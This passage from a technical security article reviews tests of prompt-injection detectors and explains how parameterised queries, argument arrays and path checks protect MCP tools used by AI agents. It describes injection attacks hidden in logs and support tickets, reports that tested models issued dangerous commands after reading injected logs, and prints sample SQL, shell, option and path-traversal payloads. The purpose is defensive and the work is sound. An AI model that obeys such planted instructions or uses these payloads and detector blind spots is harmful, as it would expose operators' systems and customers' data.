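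*PromptShield* (2025) makes the same argument about prompt injection detectors. Benign traffic usually far exceeds attack traffic, so a detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate to be usable. *PromptShield* concludes that existing detectors could not achieve it.

### How a test set can shape the score

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş re-examined their evaluation of CASCADE record by record and found that its scores depended heavily on two choices that such papers seldom explain. They had run the system on 5,000 texts, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign.

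CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person, so its measured accuracy depends on how referrals are counted. In the configuration without a language model to review doubtful cases, counting referrals as alarms gave a false-positive rate of 11.70 per cent and recall of 94.77 per cent. Counting only blocked texts lowered the false-positive rate to 1.51 per cent, but recall fell to 0.80 per cent. The system blocked 51 texts in total and referred 68.5 per cent of all traffic to a person.

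Even the 1.51 per cent figure is misleading, because all 23 benign texts that the system blocked had triggered a component meant for checking outputs, which was running on the first 100 characters of the input. This component reacted to words such as "password", including in a question about how to reset a forgotten one.

The construction of the test set mattered just as much. About two-thirds of the records consisted of another text placed inside one of five fixed wrappers. Four wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and contained signs of an attack, such as the words "hidden instruction". The fifth was neutral and appeared only around benign texts. A rule that checked only for the four malicious wrappers would have caught 72.84 per cent of all attacks with no false alarms. The rule engine with 93 patterns caught 61.05 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.05 per cent of benign texts.

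The set included most texts both with and without a wrapper, so the researchers could measure the wrapper's effect directly. It reduced the share of benign texts that CASCADE flagged from 21.2 to 3.2 per cent, and raised the share of malicious texts it flagged from 86.0 to 98.0 per cent. On distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE caught 85.8 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 21.1 per cent of benign texts. These figures may still be optimistic, because the researchers had developed CASCADE on the same data.

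*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a simpler form of the problem in an early version of its test data, where the malicious samples were single sentences of about 20 words and the benign samples were documents of about 120. A classifier could score almost perfectly by flagging short texts. The researchers fixed this by placing the malicious sentences inside documents.

Something similar could have helped MCP-Guard's SQL detector. A fragment of SQL is easy to distinguish from an English description of a tool, but much harder to distinguish from SQL that a customer pastes into a support ticket. Xing and colleagues do not report testing the second case.

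The CASCADE audit contains little evidence about SQL or shell payloads in particular. None of its five attack categories (semantic attack, tool poisoning, data exfiltration, prompt injection and tool shadowing) is specific to them, and a finer list of 31 attack types has no entry for SQL or shell injection. The closest type is probably "parameter abuse", with six records, of which the rule engine caught five and the full system four. High overall recall on such a set is therefore almost no evidence of how well a system detects interpreter payloads.

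### Misses with near-certainty

A classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold for an alarm. If missed attacks tended to score just below the threshold, a person could review the borderline cases. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) investigated whether missed attacks tend to score that close to the threshold.

The study tested Protect AI's classifier and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1 per cent of ordinary benign prompts, then kept it fixed while testing other kinds of text. All the attacks were in natural language. Some were instructions hidden in documents. Biswas divided these into instructions with openly harmful content, such as scams, and instructions that only changed the model's task, for example by telling it to answer in emoji.

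| Share of attacks missed | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Direct prompt injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Harmful instructions in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Harmless-sounding instructions in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The classifiers did well on jailbreaks, which are close to what their developers built them for, and much worse on everything else. They were also highly confident when they missed an attack. Biswas measured this as *severity*, 1 minus the average score of the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

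The thresholds largely guarantee that result. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack scores below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than about 0.97. The scores are more informative. The larger Prompt Guard gave harmful instructions in documents an average score of about 0.09, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have missed at least four in five of them, instead of the 21.7 per cent in the table.

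Biswas also varied the wording of an instruction and its surroundings separately to test what the classifiers were responding to. The larger Prompt Guard gave harmful wording an average score of about 0.1 and harmless wording almost zero, whether or not the instruction was inside a document. Protect AI's classifier responded strongly to the surroundings. Its average score for harmless-sounding instructions was 0.007 when they were placed in 600 characters of a coherent document, and 0.600 when they were placed in the same amount of meaningless padding.

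Biswas's data bear on SQL only indirectly. `' OR '1'='1` contains no threats, scams or requests to ignore instructions, so a classifier that relies on harmful wording has little to detect. But a classifier might still flag it because it doesn't look like ordinary prose. We can't tell from Biswas's data which effect is stronger.

Lowering the threshold further would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, which were already common. Protect AI's classifier flagged 46 per cent of 339 benign prompts containing words that often appear in attacks, and the two versions of Prompt Guard flagged 19 and 13 per cent.

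Biswas also tried a general-purpose language model as a judge. It missed 31 per cent of direct prompt injections, fewer than any of the three classifiers, but still missed 80.5 per cent of the harmless-sounding instructions in documents. When Biswas added a note to malicious texts saying that the content was verified as safe, the share that the judge missed rose from about 71 to 81 per cent.

### Shell commands hidden in logs

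*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) came closer to testing shell payloads. It studies assistants that read cloud system logs and run commands to fix problems. An attacker may be able to write to those logs just by causing an error, because applications often record the input that caused it. In one example, a log entry reports a permission error and gives a "resolution", a command that grants the application more access.

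Shah wrote 32 such attacks and ten harmless controls and ran them through commercial and open-source classifiers. Google's Model Armor detected none of the attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, which contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and Protect AI's classifier detected one. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect tool results.

However, Shah reports, without giving counts, that the classifiers detected the same payloads when they appeared without the log formatting. This is evidence that classifiers can recognise text containing shell commands. The surrounding log entries seem to have hidden the attacks, much as coherent documents did with Protect AI's classifier in Biswas's experiment. A classifier might do better on a payload in a customer's name, which has no such surrounding text. But Shah's payloads came with English instructions for the model, and the classifiers may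 have recognised those instead of the shell commands.

Shah also gave the logs to eight language models and recorded what they did, intercepting every command so that none ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed an injection in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. The dangerous commands were its own attempts to investigate or repair the fault, and it never copied the attacker's command. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless logs, which suggests that the injected text had influenced it.

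Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are distinct abilities. The totals for Sonnet do not quite prove this, because all 31 dangerous commands could have come from the 45 trials in which it detected nothing. In a clearer case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed a web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Newer models may behave differently from those Shah tested in April 2026, but a detector cannot stop an attack unless something acts on its warning.

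Shah reports that checking the commands the models tried to run worked better than checking the logs, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns, but it still caught only some of the dangerous commands. Shah recommends rules that automatically approve commands for reading data, ask a person before any change, and block changes to access rights and direct use of the shell. These rules apply whether or not anything has recognised the attack.

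### What classifiers are still good for

Classifiers remain useful against attacks in natural language, especially blunt ones. Munirathinam tested the pattern-matching part of an open-source detector on 8,276 attacks that were not used to design it. It caught about 92 per cent of explicit attempts to override a model's instructions and about 99 per cent of attempts to extract data. It caught 35 to 45 per cent of subtler instructions hidden in other text.

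These rates apply to attackers who do not adapt. Munirathinam also tested a detector that compares text with known attacks while allowing for synonyms, and it caught 19 of 20 attacks. An attacker who knew which synonyms it recognised could rewrite all 20 to get past it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), discussing an assistant that queries databases, says more generally that guardrails based on machine learning are open to inputs crafted to fool them, and that making them stricter produces more false positives.

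A narrow filter for interpreter payloads can be useful when an operator depends on a third-party MCP server and is waiting for a patch. It works best on an argument whose legitimate values look nothing like code. For example, a filter on a country field will raise few false alarms, though a list of permitted countries is even better because it requires no knowledge of attacks.

Classifiers can also help detect attempted attacks. If `' OR '1'='1` arrives as a customer's name, it is almost certainly an attack or a security test, even if the tool handles it safely. An operator can record the attempt, check what else the account has sent and limit its requests. An occasional false alarm then takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, but it doesn't stop a customer's order as it would if the classifier blocked calls.

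## How do parameterised queries stop SQL injection in a tool?

`find_orders` is vulnerable because it joins the customer's name to the query before the database parses it, so the name can alter the query's structure. With *parameterisation*, the database parses the query before it receives the name, so the name cannot change that structure.

The repair is small. Here is the lookup written for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, with Psycopg, a library that connects Python programs to it:

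```
cur.execute(
    "SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer = %s",
    (customer_name,))
```

The `%s` is a *placeholder* that marks where a value will go. It has no quotation marks around it, and `execute` takes the query and the name as separate arguments. This is easy to get wrong because Python also uses `%s` for its own string formatting. If the developer puts quotation marks around the placeholder and replaces the comma between the arguments with a percent sign, Python inserts the name into the query before Psycopg receives it, and the query is open to injection again.

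### Parse, bind, execute

PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, the documentation page on the messages that pass between a program and the database, describes three main steps. First, Psycopg sends a Parse message containing the query and nothing else, with the placeholder in PostgreSQL's own notation:

```
SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE customer = $1
```

The database parses this text and checks that the table and its columns exist. It also infers that `$1` must be text, because the `customer` column holds text. This produces a *prepared statement*, which PostgreSQL's *Overview* defines as the result of parsing and semantic analysis. The statement can't run yet because `$1` still needs a customer name.

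The name arrives in a Bind message, which identifies the prepared statement and supplies a value for each placeholder. The database combines the two into a *portal*, a statement that is ready to run. An Execute message then runs the portal, and the database returns the matching rows.

Each of these messages includes its own length, and a Bind message also includes the length of each value inside it. The database finds the end of the name by counting bytes, not by looking for a closing quotation mark, so no character in the name can end the value early.

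The difference is easiest to see in the parse trees. When the original tool joins the payload `' OR '1'='1` to the query, the database builds this tree:

```
SELECT
├── columns: id, item, status
├── table: orders
└── condition: OR
    ├── =
    │   ├── customer
    │   └── ''
    └── =
        ├── '1'
        └── '1'
```

The repaired tool produces this one, whatever the customer typed:

```
SELECT
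├── columns: id, item, status
├── table: orders
└── condition: =
    ├── customer
    └── $1
```

In the first tree, the payload has added an OR and a second comparison. In the second, the placeholder was already a leaf before the database received any input, and a value fills that leaf without adding branches to the tree. Every possible name therefore passes Su and Wassermann's test, which requires an input to fit beneath a single permitted node.

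When the payload is passed as the parameter, the query looks for a customer whose name is exactly those eleven characters. No customer has that name, so the query returns no rows. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security non-profit, describes the same outcome for a similar payload.

The value can still affect how fast the query runs, but not what the query means. PostgreSQL usually chooses its execution plan when it receives the Bind message, so it may use an index for a rare name and read the whole table for a common one.

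### Nothing has to recognise the attack

With a parameterised query, the database handles the name Maria Jones and the payload in exactly the same way, so there is no need to decide whether a name is dangerous, as a text classifier must. There is no threshold to set, and a new payload works no better than an old one. Quotation marks that arrive as `\u0027` make no difference either, because the JSON parser decodes them and the database then treats them as part of the name.

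Parameterised queries also help legitimate customers. O'Brian gets his orders without an error, and the developer no longer has to try to distinguish his apostrophe from an attacker's with a pattern. A customer can paste a whole SQL query into a support ticket, and the database will store it as text.

Numbers work slightly differently. If a placeholder stands for an order number and the tool sends `2 OR 1=1`, PostgreSQL tries to convert that text to a number, fails and returns an error, so it never runs `OR 1=1` as part of the query.

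All this protects only the values that the developer actually passes separately. The following code uses a placeholder and is still vulnerable:

```
cur.execute(
    "SELECT id, item FROM orders WHERE customer = '"
    + customer_name + "' AND status = %s",
    (status,))
```

The status is safe, but the name is already part of the text that the database parses.

This code gets some accidental protection because a Parse message can hold only one SQL statement, so an attacker cannot end the query with a semicolon and add a command that deletes a table. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions* calls this limit an extra defence against SQL injection. The limit does not stop `' OR '1'='1`, which stays within one statement, so preparing a query is not the same as parameterising it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) recommends that a server running whole queries written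 by a model use a prepared statement with no values, purely to enforce the one-statement limit.

### Drivers that only imitate binding

Even when code uses placeholders, some *drivers*, the libraries that connect programs to databases, insert the values into the query and send the finished text as one message. They add quotation marks and escape special characters, so the result is usually correct, but the database still parses the query and the values together.

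According to Psycopg's *Cursor types*, the older version, psycopg2, only merges values on the client, while the current version normally sends them separately. The safe `find_orders` runs on either version unchanged, so a reviewer cannot tell from that line alone which kind of protection the tool has.

A developer can check the database's log to see whether values are sent separately from the query. PT SWARM's *Hack the elephant one bite at a time* compares the two modes of PDO, a standard database interface for PHP. When PDO emulates prepared statements, the MySQL log contains one plain query with the value already in it. When the developer turns emulation off, PDO sends the template and the value separately.

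Merging on the client is much safer than joining strings by hand, but it works only if the driver and the database agree about where every piece of text begins and ends. They did not always agree in the PostgreSQL driver for Java, as NVD's *CVE-2024-1597* (2024) records. Suppose a developer wrote a minus sign directly before a placeholder for a number, and the number was itself negative:

```
template:  -?
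value:     -1
result:    --1
```

In SQL, two hyphens begin a comment. Corgea's *org.postgresql:postgresql vulnerable to SQL Injection via line comment generation* reproduces an advisory explaining that this comment could comment out the opening quotation mark of the next value on the line, so that part of the value became SQL. The attacker had to control both values, and the application had to use a non-default mode. The default mode sent the values separately and was never vulnerable. The developers of the affected applications had used placeholders as the guides advise, and their own code never joined a value to a query.

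hashkitten (2025), in *A Novel Technique for SQL Injection in PDO's Prepared Statements*, describes another failure, this time in a puzzle for a hacking competition. The code escaped everything correctly and used PDO's prepared statements, yet an injection was possible. Only one team found it. Such failures are rare and need unusual conditions, but a developer can avoid the whole class by choosing a driver mode that sends values separately.

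In that mode, according to Psycopg's guide to the current version, separate values work in ordinary statements that read or change data, but not in statements that create tables or change settings. Some of these can be written another way. For instance, PostgreSQL's `SET` command accepts no placeholder, but its function `set_config` does the same job and takes its arguments as ordinary values. A lookup like `find_orders` only reads data, so it needs no such workaround.

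### Table names, columns and sort order

Suppose the shop wants to let customers choose how `find_orders` sorts its results. The developer might try `ORDER BY %s` and pass the name of a column. PostgreSQL accepts this query, but it treats the column name as text that is the same for every row, so the sorting has no effect. A placeholder for a table name causes a syntax error.

A placeholder stands for a value, but table names and sort directions are part of the query's structure. The database cannot check a query's columns in the parsing step if it does not yet know the table, and the sort directions `ASC` and `DESC` are keywords, like `SELECT`. A developer who discovers this may give up on placeholders and paste the model's text into the query. Akamai found a flaw of this type in the Apache Doris MCP server, which did not check a database name. An unconfirmed report, VulDB's *designcomputer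 mysql_mcp_server 0.2.2 SQL Injection*, describes a similar mistake with a table name in another MCP server.

The safe solution is a fixed map from permitted choices to pieces of SQL that the developer has written:

```
SORTS = {
    "newest": "placed_on DESC",
    "oldest": "placed_on ASC",
    "status": "status ASC",
}

query = ("SELECT id, item, status FROM orders "
         "WHERE customer = %s ORDER BY " + SORTS[sort])
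cur.execute(query, (customer_name,))
```

If the model passes `newest`, the map returns `placed_on DESC`. If it passes anything else, including a fragment of SQL, Python raises an error before the database receives a query. The code joins strings, so a crude search for plus signs would flag it, but the developer wrote every string that can end up in the query. The customer's name still goes through a placeholder.

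The tool's schema can list the same three choices to help the model pick a valid one. The map should still stay in the code, because it protects the query even if a server does not enforce its schema or somebody calls the function from elsewhere.

OWASP recommends the same approach, and suggests that a tool with only two sort directions take a true-or-false argument. It regards letting users choose tables as a sign of poor design. It also warns against using one general list of valid table names. A name that is safe in one query may destroy data in another, so each query needs its own map.

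Some tools cannot have a complete map. A tool for exploring databases, for example, has to work with tables that its developer has never seen. Psycopg and PostgreSQL both provide functions that quote a name so that the database parses it as a single *identifier*, the name of a table or column. The database then treats `users; DROP TABLE orders` as the name of one table, which doesn't exist. However, quoting only protects the structure of the query. If the model supplies `users`, the query still reads the users table. A map lets the developer decide which tables are available, so a tool that relies on quoting instead needs the database account's permissions or a separate check to restrict access.

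Lists of values cause trouble for a different reason. A customer may ask about one order or about seven, and developers often build a matching list of numbers by joining strings. PostgreSQL can take the whole list as a single value:

```
cur.execute(
    "SELECT id, item, status FROM orders WHERE id = ANY(%s)",
    (order_ids,))
```

Parameterised queries don't disable wildcards in text searches. If the developer replaces `customer = %s` with `customer LIKE %s` so that people can search for part of a name, the database treats the value as a pattern in which a percent sign matches any text. A value of `%` then matches every customer with a name on record. The placeholder still prevents the value from changing the query's structure, but LIKE gives certain characters in the value a special meaning. The tool has to escape those characters or use a comparison that doesn't interpret them.

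### When the database builds a query itself

Many databases can hold *stored procedures*, pieces of code that run inside the database when a program calls them by name. OWASP considers them as effective as prepared statements if they are written safely. This does not apply to procedures that use *dynamic SQL*, which means they assemble a new query as text and run it.

Suppose that `find_orders` passes the customer's name to a stored function through a placeholder, as it should. Inside the function, another developer has written this, where `||` joins strings:

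```
EXECUTE 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE customer = '''
        || customer_name || '''' INTO total;
```

The name reaches the database function intact as a single value. The function then pastes it between quotation marks and has the database parse the result as a second query, so `' OR '1'='1` works again. Binding protects only the first query. A scan of the tool's Python code would miss the flaw because the unsafe query is built inside the database.

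The repair is the same as before, one level down:

```
EXECUTE 'SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE customer = $1'
        INTO total USING customer_name;
```

PostgreSQL's *Basic Statements*, which documents this language for stored functions, describes passing values this way as much less prone to SQL injection. The function here does not need dynamic SQL. PostgreSQL automatically turns variables into parameters in ordinary queries inside a function, so the developer could just write the SELECT statement. Dynamic SQL is useful mainly when the table or column varies, and those names must be looked up in a map or quoted inside the function too.

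Stored data can cause the same problem without any procedure. If a customer registers with the payload as a name, a parameterised query stores it safely. But a report that runs that night may read the name back and insert it directly into the text of another query. Its developer may have trusted the name because it came from the shop's own database. Every query that uses a value therefore needs a placeholder for it, wherever the value came from.

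### Anthropic's reference SQLite server

Some of the flaws in Anthropic's reference MCP server for SQLite are easy to fix with placeholders, and others are not. SQLite is a small database engine that runs inside the program that uses it, so it doesn't exchange network messages as PostgreSQL does. Like PostgreSQL, it parses a statement first and accepts values for the placeholders afterwards.

Trend Micro found that the server joined unchecked input to SQL statements, and reported this privately to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic had archived the repository on 29 May. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and that the flaw was out of scope, and it planned no patch.

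That is a reasonable position for sample code. The more than 5,000 copies don't quite support Trend Micro's inference that the flaw now exists in thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. The repository also held other reference servers, and many people who fork a repository never run its code. But archiving alone doesn't stop people from using a server. Datadog Security Labs found in August 2025 that the package for the archived Postgres server was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week.

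One of the flaws was in a tool that describes a table's columns. Theory Delta's *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* (2026), an anonymous review, quotes the line of code that pasted the table's name into a `PRAGMA` command, which SQLite uses to look up information about the database itself. The developer could not have used a placeholder there, because a table name is an identifier. SQLite's `pragma_table_info` function gives the same information but takes the name as an ordinary value.

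Trend Micro recommends that anyone with a copy replace joined strings with placeholders and restrict table names to an approved list. It also gives a quick patch for the tools that run queries, which accepts a query and an optional list of values and refuses any query that contains a semicolon.

The patch helps less than it seems to, because the server's tools for reading and writing data each take a complete SQL statement as input, according to Glama's copy of the documentation, *SQLite MCP Server*. With the patch, a model can pass values separately, but it can also write them into the query as before and leave the parameter list empty, so that the database has nothing to bind. The check for semicolons misses `' OR '1'='1` and would reject a harmless support ticket that contained a semicolon.

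For a support desk, a fixed-template tool would be a better repair. It could be called `create_ticket` and take only the text of the ticket:

```
db.execute(
    "INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES (?, 'pending')",
    (body,))
```

This tool would store the entire malicious message from Trend Micro's illustration, including the SQL, as the text of one pending ticket. The attacker could not mark a ticket as open, because the developer wrote the status into the query, so any check on pending tickets would run.

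### Safely stored text can still mislead a model

The attacker's instructions to the model are still in the ticket, though, because the database correctly stores a customer's text exactly as written. When the assistant later reads the ticket, those instructions become part of the model's input, and the model may follow them.

A placeholder cannot prevent this because it separates values from SQL, and the model does not parse SQL. The model receives the ticket as text alongside the rest of its input. Escaping wouldn't help either. It neutralises characters that have a special role in SQL's grammar, such as quotation marks, but a sentence such as "email the customer file to this address" contains no such characters.

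Anybody who can submit a ticket can write instructions for the model in plain English, so the attacker needed the SQL injection only to get round the check on pending tickets. Parameterisation closes that route. The operator then relies on the check, which may not be very good at catching subtle instructions.

The damage then depends on what the assistant can do after reading the ticket. Trend Micro advises operators to restrict access to tools such as email when an assistant works with high privileges, and to add approval steps. It also suggests reviewing where an assistant trusts text merely because it comes from an internal database, which may hold tickets written by strangers.

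### A correct query for the wrong customer

Parameterisation also does not control who may see a record. A stranger who gives Maria Jones's name still receives her orders. Asking for a customer number instead would not help, because her number is valid whoever sends it. OWASP makes the same point about web applications, where an attacker can replace one valid value with another to reach a record that the application may access but the attacker may not.

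The tool therefore needs an identity that does not come from the model. A logged-in customer has a session on the shop's server, and the tool can take the customer number from there:

```
cur.execute(
    "SELECT id, item, status FROM orders "
    "WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
    (order_id, session.customer_id))
```

The model now supplies only the order number. The tool's schema has no argument for a customer's name or number, so the model can't supply somebody else's. If a stranger asks for one of Maria's orders, the query finds no row that satisfies both conditions, and the tool gives the same answer as for an order that doesn't exist. That also keeps the stranger from learning which order numbers are in use.

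Both values go through placeholders and the database handles them identically, so the protection comes from the source of the second value. Filtering by the session's own number doesn't work for staff who may look up any customer, so the tool has to check the employee's role before it runs the query.

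## How can commands, file paths and web addresses be parameterised?

Shell commands, file paths and web addresses cannot have placeholders as SQL queries can, though the operating system offers a close substitute for commands. Paths and web addresses are harder, because a value can arrive unaltered and still point to a file or machine that the developer did not mean to expose.

### What a shell does before a program starts

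The tool that lists a customer's files hands a line of text to a shell:

```
os.system("ls orders/" + customer_name)
```

According to *3.1.1 Shell Operation* in the GNU Project's Bash manual, Bash splits such a line into words and operators, then groups these into commands. Next it performs *expansions*, which replace certain characters with other text, and sets up redirections, which can send output to a file. It starts `ls` only after these steps.

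Bash acts on the semicolon in the name `jones; whoami` during the splitting and grouping, and on other special characters in the later steps. It expands an asterisk into the names of everything in the folder, so a customer called `*` gets a list of every customer's files. When it reaches `$(whoami)`, it runs `whoami` and substitutes the output.

The safe version gives Python the program and its argument as separate items in a list:

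```
subprocess.run(["ls", "orders/" + customer_name])
```

Python now starts `ls` directly, so no shell parses the name. `ls` receives `orders/jones; whoami` as one argument, looks for a folder with that name and reports that none exists. Python's documentation states that all characters, including those with a special meaning to a shell, can safely be passed to a program this way. On Linux, a zero byte marks the end of each argument. Python raises an error if a value contains one, so a value cannot end early and start another argument.

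This works much like a prepared statement. The developer fixes the program and the number of arguments, and the value fills one position, whatever it contains.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, has a function for each approach. According to the Node.js documentation, `exec` starts a shell and runs a command inside it, while `execFile` starts the program directly by default. The documentation's *Child Process* page warns developers never to pass unsanitised user input to `exec`.

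A developer can lose the protection by adding `shell=True` to the Python call, or by passing a list that starts a shell, such as `["sh", "-c", command]`. If a tool needs a shell, `shlex.quote` can escape the value, but this works only if the function's quoting rules match the shell's. A database driver that merges values into the query has a similar limitation.

Passing a command as a list of arguments is less reliable on Windows. A Windows program receives a single command line, so Python joins the list into one string and the program splits it again. The problem is worse for batch files, which Windows runs through its command shell even if the developer passed a list, according to *subprocess.Popen on a Windows batch file always acts as if shell=True*, a discussion on Python's issue tracker. Python's documentation now warns that this shell may parse the arguments without any escaping.

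### When a program treats a value as an option

Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Suppose that the developer tidies up the tool by starting `ls` inside the `orders` folder:

```
subprocess.run(["ls", customer_name], cwd="orders")
```

A customer called `-R` now gets a list of every file in every customer's folder, because `-R` makes `ls` list all subfolders. This happens even though the command ran without a shell and `ls` received the argument exactly as the customer typed it. The attack is called *option injection* or argument injection. The earlier version was safe from it by luck, because its argument always began with `orders/`.

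*Avoiding Command Injection in Node.js*, a guide for developers, compares argument arrays with parameterised SQL but warns that a program's own options can still be dangerous. For example, `find`, a program for searching folders, has options that can read and write arbitrary files. The guide considers user-supplied values in an array usually acceptable, but advises against letting users choose options through a free-form string.

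The usual remedy is an *option terminator*, a double hyphen after which a program treats every argument as an ordinary value:

```
subprocess.run(["ls", "--", customer_name], cwd="orders")
```

In `ls -- -R`, the double hyphen marks the end of the options, so `ls` looks for a folder called `-R`. This is a convention that the operating system does not enforce. `find` may treat an argument with a leading hyphen as part of its search expression even after a double hyphen. In some commands, the version-control program Git uses the double hyphen to separate version names from file names, so it treats a version name placed after the double hyphen as a file name. Recent versions of Git have a separate marker, `--end-of-options`, to end the options. A developer therefore has to check each program's manual.

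A developer can attach a value to its option with an equals sign, as in `--author=<name>`. The argument then begins with text that the developer wrote, so a name of `-R` is parsed as a name and not as another option.

If the model needs to choose between options, the tool can offer a fixed map like the one for sort orders in SQL. Here is a tool that shows what changed since a given version of a project:

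```
VIEWS = {"summary": "--stat", "full": "--patch"}

def show_changes(view, commit):
    if not re.fullmatch("[0-9a-f]{40}", commit):
        raise ValueError("not a full commit number")
    return subprocess.run(
        ["git", "diff", VIEWS[view], commit],
        cwd=PROJECT, capture_output=True, text=True)
```

The developer wrote the program's name, the subcommand `diff` and both possible options. The model chooses a view and supplies a commit number, which cannot begin with a hyphen because Git generates commit numbers from the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.

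Fixing the subcommand matters because a permitted program may do much more than the developer intended, as IBM's testers found with the bug-fixing assistant's command filter. An array also gives no protection when the program is an interpreter. If the developer passes a model's text to Python with the option `-c`, Python runs it as code, which makes the tool free-form.

The history of one open-source Git server for MCP, separate from Anthropic's, suggests that developers easily stop after the first repair. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025) records that versions before 2.1.5 put unchecked input into calls to `exec`. According to an automated analysis in Miggo's *CVE-2025-53107* (2025), which lists 23 affected functions, the patch replaced these calls with `execFile` throughout the server. Yet VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reports option injection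 in three tools of the same server, in versions up to 2.15.3. If Miggo's account of the patch is right, passing arguments as an array ended the shell injection but still allowed input to be read as Git options.

Often the tool does not need to run another program. Python can list a folder with `os.listdir("orders/" + customer_name)`, which starts no process and takes no command-line options that an attacker could inject. But the call still opens whatever folder the path leads to.

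### Keeping a file path inside a folder

Some parts of a file path have special meanings. Slashes separate folders, and two dots mean the folder above, so adding the "name" `../invoices` to `orders/` gives `orders/../invoices`, which leads to the shop's invoices. *Symbolic links*, which are entries in a folder that point somewhere else, can also lead out of the folder, and a search of the path's text for two dots would miss them.

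The tool therefore has to work out where the path leads before it can judge it:

```
ORDERS = Path("/srv/orders").resolve()

def read_note(name):
    path = (ORDERS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(ORDERS):
        raise ValueError("outside the orders folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

`resolve` must run first. It removes the relative parts and follows links to find the real location, which `is_relative_to` then compares with the permitted folder, one part of the path at a time. If the name begins with a slash, Python discards `ORDERS` when it joins the two and uses the name alone. The check catches this because it examines the joined result.

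Comparing paths as plain text would be weaker, because a test for whether a path starts with `/srv/orders` would also accept `/srv/orders-backup`. *fsguard-mcp*, a page promoting an alternative server, attributes two 2025 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's filesystem server to this kind of test, which symbolic links and similarly named folders defeated.

`read_note` still has a gap between checking the path and opening the file. If `jones` is an ordinary folder when `resolve` runs, but somebody replaces it with a link to `/srv/invoices` before `read_text` opens the file, the tool reads from a location that the check didn't approve. An attacker needs a way to change the folder at the right moment, such as a second tool that can create links while this one runs. That is unlikely in a folder that only the shop writes to, but much more likely in a workspace where an agent runs code.

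The operating system can close this gap by resolving the path and opening the file in a single operation. A second check would not close it, because the folder can change after that check too. On Linux, a program opens the permitted folder and then calls `openat2` with the setting `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The kernel, the core of the operating system, follows the path from that folder and returns an error if any step leads outside it. The kernel also returns an error if folders move during the lookup and it cannot rule out an escape, in which case the program can try again. If the call succeeds, the program receives a handle to the open file, so later changes to the path do not affect what it reads. The Go programming language offers similar protection through `os.Root` in its standard library.

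These calls protect only files that the tool opens itself. If the tool passes a checked path to a program such as Git, that program looks the path up again, and it may now lead to a different file. In that case, the permissions of the account that runs the tool have to limit the damage.

These measures don't limit customers to their own files. `smith/note.txt` lies inside the orders folder, so `read_note` returns it to Maria Jones. The developer can set the permitted folder from the customer number in the logged-in session, as in the SQL lookup. Better still, the tool can accept an order number instead of a path and build the whole path itself.

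### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's Git server for MCP had problems with both options and paths. The server gives a model tools for working with *repositories*, the folders in which Git keeps a project's files and their history. The security company Cyata found three flaws in it in 2025. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker could exploit them through prompt injection, for instance by planting instructions in a project's README file, without direct access to the victim's machine.

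CVE-2025-68145 arose because the server did not enforce its `--repository` setting, which an operator could use to name one repository. The server used the `repo_path` argument in each tool call without comparing it with that setting, so a model could work on any repository that the server process could reach. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes the fix, which resolves both paths, follows symbolic links and verifies that the requested path lies inside the permitted one before any Git operation. This is the same approach as in `read_note`, with the same possible gap between check and use. It also requires the operator to configure a repository.

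The flaw in `git_init`, CVE-2025-68143, was more serious in combination with other tools. `git_init` could turn any folder the server could reach into a repository, and the server's other tools could then read the folder's files into the model's context. Cyata also managed to execute code by pairing the Git server with a tool that could write files, because Git can run commands named in a repository's configuration. The maintainers deleted `git_init` rather than restricting its path, which removed the need to validate its arguments. GitLab notes that the server was only supposed to work on existing repositories.

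CVE-2025-68144 was an option injection. This was the vulnerable line:

```
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

A call to the Python library GitPython starts the Git program and passes it the arguments, though it looks like an ordinary library call. The `target` argument was supposed to name a version of the project. Git's `diff` command has an option that writes the result to a file, so a `target` containing that option could overwrite any file the server could change. The argument for the number of context lines did not have this problem because the developer had attached it to its option with an equals sign.

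MITRE's record of CVE-2025-68144 (2025) describes a two-part fix. The server rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that the value refers to an actual version before running the command. The second check alone would stop most options, since an option is not normally the name of a version. The first covers the case where somebody has created a version name that begins with a hyphen. It hardly affects legitimate users, because Git's ordinary commands do not let people create such branch names.

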